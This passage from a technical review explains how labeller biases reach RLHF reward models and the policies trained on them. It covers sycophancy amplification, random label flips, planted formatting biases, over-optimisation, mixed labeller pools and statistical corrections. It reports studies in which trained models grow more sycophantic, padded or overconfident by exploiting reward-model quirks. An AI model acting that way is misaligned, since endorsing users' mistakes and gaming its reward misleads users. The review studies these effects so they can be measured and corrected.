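Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this result and apply it to sycophancy. Let g be any measurable property of a response. For sycophancy, g is 1 if the response endorses a false belief that the user has expressed, and 0 if it does not. Under the ideal policy, the average of g changes by

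Cov(g, exp(r/η)) / E[exp(r/η)],

where both the covariance and the average E are taken over the starting model's responses. The proof is short. The new average of g is E[g·exp(r/η)] / E[exp(r/η)], and subtracting the old average, E[g], leaves the covariance on top. Training therefore makes agreement more common exactly when the starting model's agreeable responses tend to have larger values of exp(r/η).

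If the penalty is strong enough that the policy moves only a little, the change is approximately Cov(g, r)/η. For confidence in the normal example, Cov(f, r) is b, so the change is again b/η. Training therefore increases a property that a response either has or lacks, such as agreement, if responses with the property receive a higher average reward than those without it.

In the exact formula, the change is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of the starting model's responses that agree with the false belief, so training has little agreement to amplify if that model almost never agrees. When the penalty is weak, exp(r/η) depends mostly on the highest scores, so a few agreeable responses with exceptional scores can make agreement more common even if agreeable responses score worse on average.

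Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward gap back to the labels. For every pairing of a response that agrees with the user and one that corrects the user, they take the log-odds that labellers choose the agreeable one, and then average these log-odds. If Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce the labellers' choices exactly, the reward favours agreement on average if and only if this average is above zero. The agreeable response can therefore win most of the pairings and still have a lower reward on average. For example, if it gets 55% of the votes in nine pairings out of ten and 5% in the tenth, the average log-odds are −0.11, so the fitted reward favours correction. If the scores can reproduce the choices only roughly, the average log-odds have to exceed a margin that depends on how far the scores are from fitting the choices.

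One study tested how often public reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, for instance with the words "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, it generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with the reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the responses that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score.

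They then used best-of-n sampling to test whether this gap predicts behaviour. Drawing more samples made the selected response more likely to endorse the mistake on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and more likely to correct it on the others. A model trained with PPO was more sycophantic overall than the model it started from, although the reward favoured correction on most prompts.

These tests are stronger evidence that a policy learns its reward model's bias than that a reward model learns its labellers' bias. Shapira and colleagues did not measure what the reward models' labellers had preferred, and a reward model may also favour a wrong answer because it cannot identify the right one. They conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, since that person may share the mistake. Anthropic's crowdworkers and Chatbot Arena's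 users both label replies to their own messages.

### Flipped labels and planted lists

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) tested how well reward models withstand random labelling errors. They reversed a random share of the labels in four datasets, including Anthropic's comparisons and votes from Chatbot Arena, and trained models with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters. They report that performance held up until 30 to 40% of the labels were reversed.

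The detailed results are a little less reassuring. With 30% of labels reversed, 14 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept between 89% and 95% of their best accuracy. The other two kept 85% and 79%. These percentages make the results look better than they are, because guessing scores 50%. If a model's best accuracy is 70%, it would keep 71% of that by guessing, and if it kept 79%, it would be right only 55% of the time.

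The models' predictions changed the way the flip formula implies. As Shen and colleagues reversed more labels, the predicted probabilities moved towards 50%, but the preferred response usually stayed the same. On the UltraFeedback dataset, models trained on the original labels had been too confident, so reversing labels improved calibration and reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.183 to 0.086.

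*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced labels with random ones and found a similarly gradual decline. With half of the labels random, the reward model scored 75.7% on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models pick the better response. With three quarters random, it scored 72.2%. It fell almost to chance, at 53.2%, only when all the labels were random. A random label is right about half of the time, so making three quarters of the labels random is like reversing 37.5% of them. In the same experiments, a uniform shift in how labellers use the rating scale did little harm. That error is systematic, but it is not tied to any feature of the responses, so the model does not learn to reward a feature because of it.

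A reward model needs far fewer labels to learn a bias if they all favour the same feature. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) started with UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4, and removed every example that contained a list or bold text. They then added a small number of pairs in which the two responses differed only in formatting, and labelled the formatted one as better. They tested the resulting reward models on 200 new pairs of the same kind for each format.

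| Planted pairs as a share of the data | Prefers the list | Prefers the bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

The dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.14% is at most about 100 pairs. Those were enough to raise the preference for lists from an even split to 71.5%.

One biased labeller in a thousand would not necessarily have the same effect on an ordinary dataset. In the experiment, the planted pairs were the model's only evidence about lists, because the researchers had removed all the rest. The formatted response also won every time, and no difference in content could have explained why. In ordinary data, if 1% of labels always went to the list and the others split evenly, lists would win 50.5% of the time. The experiment shows that a reward model readily learns a consistent pattern when nothing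 else in the data contradicts it. Labellers who all favour the same feature would produce such a pattern.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues trained language models against a reward model with a planted bias towards lists and bold text, and the models came to use more of both. The effect was larger when the reward model scored new answers from the language model throughout training than when it scored a single batch at the start. A model trained the first way on 20,000 prompts was about as biased as one trained the second way on 60,000. Adding a list is easier than improving an answer, so training for reward tends to produce more lists before it produces better answers.

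### Random error can still do harm

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that random error can make a policy worse as well as raise labelling costs, the only effect the four steps suggest. It compared policies trained on about 10,000 labelled pairs from three sources: crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk, a pool of 13 simulated labellers whose choices were reversed 25% of the time, and a single GPT-4 prompt that labelled very consistently. With crowdworkers and the noisy simulated pool, optimising the policy harder raised its win rate at first and then lowered it, while the reward kept rising. This pattern, known as over-optimisation, did not occur with the GPT-4 labels.

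Further tests suggested that the reversed labels were the main cause. Over-optimisation appeared when Dubois and colleagues randomly reversed some of the labels from the single GPT-4 prompt, but not when they used all 13 simulated labellers without reversing any. Of the rates they tried, 25% was the lowest that produced over-optimisation; 17.5% did not.

This argument assumes unlimited labels. With 10,000 pairs, random errors do not cancel completely, so each response's score ends up somewhat too high or too low. Picking the highest-scoring of many samples then favours responses whose scores are too high. Suppose that true quality and the remaining error are independent and normally distributed with the same spread. On average, half of the chosen response's lead over the mean score will be error, however many samples there are. Its true quality still rises with the number of samples, but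 more slowly than it would without the error. For true quality to fall, errors must be especially large among the highest-scoring responses, which is plausible because those responses are often unlike anything in the training data.

This also explains how flipping 25% of labels can ruin a policy in one experiment while flipping 30% barely affects accuracy in another. Shen and colleagues tested their reward models on ordinary pairs, most of which do not involve extreme scores. Best-of-n sampling with n = 1,024, as in *AlpacaFarm*, selects responses with extreme scores.

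Leftover random error shrinks as the dataset grows, whereas the shared bias b stays the same. Random error also has no fixed direction, so it should cause different faults in a policy trained on a fresh set of labels, while the shared bias should cause the same fault each time.

*AlpacaFarm* could not have detected harm from a shared bias, because the same kind of labeller both trained and judged each policy. The crowdworkers preferred the longer of two answers 62% of the time and the one with a list 69% of the time. When the researchers selected answers with a reward model trained on the crowdworkers' choices, the average length rose from 278 characters with no selection to 479 for the best of 4, 565 for the best of 16 and 680 for the best of 128. If the crowdworkers overvalued length, they would have counted the extra text as an improvement.

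### Biases that do not come from labellers

A reward model can also acquire a bias that its labellers do not have. This may have happened with padding in the models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested. If a model cannot detect quality directly, and quality tends to rise by an amount a for each unit of f, the model will give f a weight of roughly a + b. A better model, or training pairs in which f and quality are not correlated, would reduce the a term but not the b term.

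A reward model may also get a bias from the language model it starts from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) trained reward models from Llama and Gemma base models on the same data with the same settings, and found that they still favoured different values. These differences matched those between the base models. Since the reward models learned from the same labels, the labellers cannot have caused the differences.

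The planted-list experiment is weak evidence of the same thing. The reward model scored bold text higher in 57.5% of 200 test pairs before its preference data included any bold text. The standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so the result is only about two standard errors above the 50% expected by chance.

Pretraining could also counteract a pool's bias. A base model that already distinguishes a good answer from a confident one may need many biased labels before its scores change. But whatever the base model, training on labels from a biased pool moves the reward towards that pool's choices, and a larger dataset moves it further. A project that buys more labels to remove a bias from pretraining may replace it with the bias of its labellers.

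### Mixed pools

Not every label need come from the same pool. If a share w of the labels comes from researchers and the rest from crowdworkers, the loss for a pair is lowest at the weighted average

wP₁ + (1 − w)P₂,

where P₁ and P₂ are the shares of researchers and crowdworkers who choose A. In the example, 60% of unbiased researchers choose the better answer and 40% of crowdworkers do. If researchers supply one label in ten, the reward model learns to predict 42%, and the worse answer still gets the higher score. The better answer comes out ahead only if researchers supply more than half of the labels. If the crowdworkers' bias were stronger than this, it would take an even larger share.

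The compromise is less straightforward when more than two responses compete, because each response has only one score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that a Bradley-Terry reward fitted to a mixed population ranks responses by a voting rule called Borda count. A response's Borda count is the chance that a randomly chosen labeller prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) gives the same result for unlimited comparisons and a fully flexible reward.

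Under this rule, the researchers' preferred answer can lose even when they supply most of the labels. Suppose that 60% of the labels come from researchers, who all rank a concise answer first, a confident one second and a padded one last. The other 40% come from crowdworkers, who rank the confident answer first, the padded one second and the concise one last. The concise answer wins 60% of its comparisons against each rival, for an average of 60%. The confident answer wins only 40% of its comparisons with the concise one but all of those with the padded one, for an average of 70%. The reward model therefore scores the confident answer highest, even though the concise one wins most of their direct comparisons. Without the padded answer in the dataset, the concise one would have come first, so the result depends partly on which responses the designer chose to compare.

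Borda count has long had a reputation for favouring bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. But random label flips at a uniform rate don't change its ranking, because they move every response's average win rate towards 50% by the same factor.

When labellers disagree, reward models in practice reproduce their choices less faithfully than the mathematics suggests. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and found that the models often scored one response clearly above the other even when labellers had disagreed about which was better. One model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings after the researchers had combined each pair's labels, scored the two responses 1.57 points apart on average when labellers agreed and 1.22 points apart when they disagreed.

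Combining the labels removes the evidence of disagreement before training, but models trained on every individual label had much the same problem. This is probably because a model has only a few labels for each pair and must predict the rest from features the pair shares with others. It can then match the pool's average choices across many similar pairs but miss disagreement about a particular pair. If the pool usually favours the more confident answer, the model may predict that preference even for a pair on which the labellers were evenly split.

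## Ways to correct for a pool's bias

Labels from one pool cannot reveal a bias that the whole pool shares. In the earlier example, labellers choose the cautious answer A over the confident answer B 40% of the time, which is log-odds of −0.4. This result would occur if A were better by 0.4 and the labellers overvalued confidence by 0.8, but also if B were better by 0.4 and the labellers had no bias.

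Ferrara and colleagues state this limit exactly. Suppose that labeller k prefers A to B with log-odds

r(A) − r(B) + θₖ[δ(A) − δ(B)],

where δ is 1 for a response with some feature, such as a confident tone, and 0 for a response without it, and θₖ is labeller k's bias towards the feature. Adding c to the reward for the feature and subtracting c from every θₖ changes no choice, so the labels cannot fix the average bias. They fix the differences between labellers only if a chain of shared comparisons links them all, each with the feature on only one side.

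The project therefore has to set c using something other than the pool's labels. It can use a second pool that it trusts more, facts that anyone can check, or a decision that a certain feature should not count.

### Better working conditions

Giving labellers clearer instructions, reference material and more time can reduce a bias before it reaches the labels. This remedy assumes that labellers would make the same choices as the reference judges if they had the same facts and understood the task in the same way, so it doesn't correct a bias that comes from different standards.

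The results so far are mixed. Stiennon and colleagues trained their contractors, who agreed with researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. Hosking and colleagues told their crowdworkers to check facts, but a confident tone still seems to have misled the workers. A project could measure the effect of extra time and tools by giving them to a random half of its labellers and comparing the two halves' choices on the same pairs.

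If labellers spend longer on each label, a project can buy fewer labels, but this can be worthwhile. By the earlier estimate, 65,000 comparisons measure a pool's liking for confidence with a standard error of less than 0.01, and a tenth as many would give a standard error of about 0.03. If labellers who took ten times as long had a bias of 0.4 instead of 0.8, the reduction in bias would far outweigh the loss of precision. But a reward model has much else to learn from its labels, so a project with a small dataset might not be able to spare them.

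### Selecting labellers who agree with researchers

OpenAI's InstructGPT team screened labeler applicants partly for agreement with the researchers. It also scored the answers they wrote to sensitive prompts, with a soft cut-off of 6 out of 7. The company could not legally hire by demographic group, so to get a broad range of knowledge, the team asked applicants which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive content for.

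Selecting for agreement relies on the researchers' judgement being the right standard and on some applicants already sharing it. If every applicant overvalues confidence by 0.8, screening removes careless people but leaves the bias unchanged. If applicants vary, screening can find people who judge as the researchers do, but they will tend to share the researchers' biases too. Suppose the researchers overvalue caveats, giving them a bias towards confidence of −0.3. A perfect screening test would then move the pool's bias from 0.8 to −0.3, a smaller error in the opposite direction. The agreement rate would not reveal this error because it is measured against the researchers' own judgements.

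### When the dissenter is right

Some projects instead drop the labellers who agree least with the others. Suppose eight of ten labellers always pick the more confident answer, which is the worse one in 30% of pairs, and the other two check the facts and pick the better one. Those two agree with the majority on 70% of pairs, so a cut-off of 75% agreement removes them. The share of correct labels then falls from 76% to 70%, even though agreement between labellers rises from 89% to 100%.

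Majority voting overrules the same two people one pair at a time, which exaggerates the bias in the same way. Voting and filtering work well against random error, where a lone dissenter has usually made a slip, but they do harm when the dissenter has noticed something the others missed. The InstructGPT paper raises a related problem about values, which is that when a text mainly affects a minority group, that group's preferences may deserve more weight than an average gives them.

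Keeping only the pairs on which labellers agree does not remove a shared bias either, since people with the same bias agree. When a labeller dissents, a project can learn more by having someone check the pair than by discarding it.

### Subtracting a measured bias

Researchers can estimate the crowd's bias by having experts relabel a small part of its comparisons, then subtract that estimate from the crowd's results on the rest. This is a form of prediction-powered inference, which *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes as combining a small labelled sample with predictions on a large unlabelled one. Here the crowd's labels serve as the predictions.

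Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the idea to the training loss. With crowd labels as the cheap source, their formula is

corrected loss = L_crowd(N) − [L_crowd(n) − L_expert(n)].

L_crowd(N) is the average loss on N comparisons that only the crowd has labelled. The bracket contains the average losses on n comparisons that both groups have labelled, computed first with the crowd's labels and then with the experts'. The two crowd terms cancel on average, which leaves the loss that expert labels would have given.

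The bias cancels only if the n comparisons are a random sample of the same kind of comparisons as the N comparisons. If different models wrote the responses in the two sets, Xia and colleagues reweight the n comparisons. The basic method would not be valid if experts received only the disputed pairs, because it assumes that nobody used earlier labels to choose the pairs.

Suppose crowdworkers choose the confident answer in 60% of 10,000 pairs. On another 400 pairs, they choose it 62% of the time and experts choose it 43%. The estimated bias is 19 percentage points, so the corrected share is 60 − 19 = 41%.

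This correction is less precise than it looks. The 400 expert labels alone give 43%, with a standard error of 2.5 points. If the crowd and the experts differ on 31% of the shared pairs, the corrected figure has a standard error of 2.7 points, so the crowd's 10,000 labels have made the estimate slightly worse. Researchers can avoid this by giving the crowd's labels a weight λ:

estimate = 43% + λ(60% − 62%).

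Setting λ to 1 gives 41% again. The best value here is about 0.42, which gives an estimate of 42.2% with a standard error of 2.2 points. About 490 expert labels alone would have given the same precision, so the crowd's 10,000 labels improved precision as much as about 90 more expert labels would have.

More crowd labels would hardly help. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, prove that while a correction of this kind removes all of the bias, its variance generally cannot fall below a floor S/n. Here S is the part of the variation in expert labels that the cheap labels do not explain. Their own method leaves some bias in place to reduce the variance. With plentiful cheap labels, the best fraction of the bias to remove is

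a = B² / (B² + S/n),

where B is the size of the bias. In the example, B is 0.19 and S/n is about 0.0005, so the project should remove 99% of the bias. If the bias were only one percentage point, it should remove 17%, because a full correction would add more noise than it was worth.

Xia and colleagues tested their correction by flipping 40% of the labels in several datasets and then restoring the true labels on a fifth of the data. In one task, a small model learned to write positive film reviews. When trained on the mixed labels without the correction, it beat its starting version 83.9% of the time. The correction raised this to 93.3%, close to the 96.1% it reached when all the labels were true.

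This is weak evidence about biased crowds, because random flips add noise, not a shared bias. Xia and colleagues also did not compare the result with training on the restored fifth alone. In both papers, the cheap labels are meant to come from AI judges, but the same arithmetic applies to crowdworkers. Any expert bias remains in the corrected labels.

### A bias coefficient for each labeller

Ferrara and colleagues build the formula with θₖ into direct preference optimization (DPO) and call the result BA-DPO. They train the policy and the coefficients together, splitting each θₖ into an average for the whole pool and each labeller's deviation from it. If a labeller is biased towards a feature, the policy learns less when they pick the response that has it and more when they pick against the bias.

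To test BA-DPO on a known bias, they ended each response with a signature whose first name suggested a gender and a race, and simulated 60 labellers who favoured some names over others. Ordinary DPO raised the share of women's names in the smaller model's signatures from 50% to 96%, and the share of names associated with black people from 52% to 99%. BA-DPO raised them to 54% and 60%. On MultiPref, which used real labellers, BA-DPO lengthened the smaller model's answers about half as much as DPO did.

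These results are consistent with the limit on what can be learned from labels, even though the simulated labellers shared much of their bias. The labels determined only the differences between labellers, and the average came from a default. BA-DPO starts with every bias at zero and, in these experiments, ends with a policy that keeps roughly the starting model's rate of the feature. This is reasonable for names in a signature. For length, it may also remove extra content that readers would have found useful, and the labels cannot be used to measure how much.

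Treating an amount c as quality instead of bias multiplies the policy's odds of producing a response with the feature by e^(c/η), where η is the penalty on drifting from the starting model. With c = 0.8 and η = 0.2, this factor is about 55.

Ferrara and colleagues suggest that including a few labellers known to be unbiased could determine the pool's average bias. In principle one is enough. If a researcher's bias, θ, is zero and the researcher has labelled some of the same pairs as the pool, the differences between labellers give everyone else's bias.

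Without such a reference or assumption, modelling disagreement between labellers does not help with a bias they all share. Ferrara and colleagues also tried Group-DRO, which gives more weight to the groups of labellers whose choices the model fits worst. It removed only 4 to 18% of the shift in names, because a bias that every group shares causes no disagreement between them.

### Learning whom to trust

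Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each labeller a trust coefficient αₖ that multiplies the whole difference in reward:

P(k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αₖ[R(A) − R(B)])).

If αₖ is positive, the model treats the labeller's choices as evidence of which response is better. If it is near zero, the model gives those choices almost no weight, and if it is negative, the model reverses them. Labels from someone who has misread the scale and always marks the worse response as better therefore become useful.

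However, reversing the sign of R and of every αₖ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the labels cannot be used to tell which side is right. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by starting with equal trust in every labeller and a reward of zero, so that the first training step follows the majority. In 200 simulated runs with three reliable labellers and one who tended to choose the worse option, the method always found the correct reward. With one reliable labeller and three who tended to choose the worse option, it never did, and it learned to reverse the reliable labeller's choices.

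A pool with a shared bias is also a majority, so the method would treat it as more reliable than a dissenting researcher. A single coefficient also describes such a bias poorly. People who overvalue confidence may judge well when both answers sound equally sure, but αₖ applies to all their choices alike. Hosseini and colleagues tested the method only with simulated labellers, on invented data and robot control tasks.

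### Removing a named feature

Researchers who decide that length should not count can subtract a penalty for it from the reward. They can instead add training pairs in which the version with the unwanted feature is labeled as worse, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did. Neither approach needs a second pool, but both work only if the researchers are right about the feature.

A length penalty can overcorrect. Ferrara and colleagues tried an existing one on MultiPref and found that it removed 77 to 89% of the length that DPO had added, but left the models favouring shorter answers. At the penalty's originally published strength, answers fell to 138 tokens and 70% of them contained Markdown, compared with 62% under ordinary DPO.

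In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found a similar shift from length to confidence. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model four times with no length penalty and four times at each of two penalty strengths.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
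| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the changes in both. Overconfidence may not explain all of the lost accuracy, since shorter answers also leave less room for reasoning.

The earlier example with normal curves shows how this can happen. Suppose that length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5 in the starting model's answers, because hedges take up words, and that the reward gives each a weight of 0.8. Training then raises average confidence by (0.8 − 0.5 × 0.8)/η, or 0.4/η, and raises length by the same amount. If researchers remove length from the reward, the increase in confidence doubles to 0.8/η and length falls by 0.4/η. Confidence rises more, even though its own reward is unchanged, because training no longer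 favors longer answers, which tend to be less confident.

Correcting a reward for one bias can move the bias to another feature. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can reliably detect this, even if the testers know the true quality of every response. The same corrected reward can succeed with one starting model and fail with another. Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 papers on correcting such biases and found none that reported enough to show that a bias had been removed rather than moved. They recommend optimizing at least two starting models against the corrected reward, then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. The bias could still move to a feature that nobody measures.

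### What a dataset has to record

Many of these corrections require records that some datasets lack. Jha tried to compare pools in four datasets but could use only two, because HelpSteer2 came with combined scores and no labeller identities, and no two people in PRISM had rated the same conversation.

| What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| A code for each labeller | Estimating each person's bias or reliability |
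| The pool each labeller came from | Comparing crowdworkers with experts or researchers |
| The instructions, tools and time allowed | Finding out whether working conditions caused a bias |
| Several people's labels on some of the same comparisons | Estimating differences between labellers and between pools |
| Repeated labels from the same person | Separating random error from stable preferences |

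Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that one person's choices may also shift with the conditions of the work. Checking this requires the time of each label and its place in the session.

The dataset should keep every label as the labeller gave it. In MultiPref, Jha found that crowdworkers and experts chose opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of pairs, depending on the rule for resolving ties and split votes. If a project releases only the winners, nobody else can find out how much its rule affected them.

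Combined labels can also hide how strongly people feel. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that when there are two types of user, no method can learn which response has the higher average reward without information about the labellers. If 70% of labellers favour A with log-odds of 1 and the other 30% favour B with log-odds of 4, A wins 52% of the labels, even though B's average reward is 0.5 higher. A pool in which everyone slightly preferred A would produce the same 52%.

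Researchers have to plan the shared comparisons before labelling begins. If every comparison gets only one label, the labellers have no comparisons in common, and the labels alone cannot determine even the differences between their biases. A random subset of the comparisons should also go to the experts or researchers who serve as the reference. Ferrara and colleagues recommend treating labellers' identifiers and estimates of their biases as personal data.
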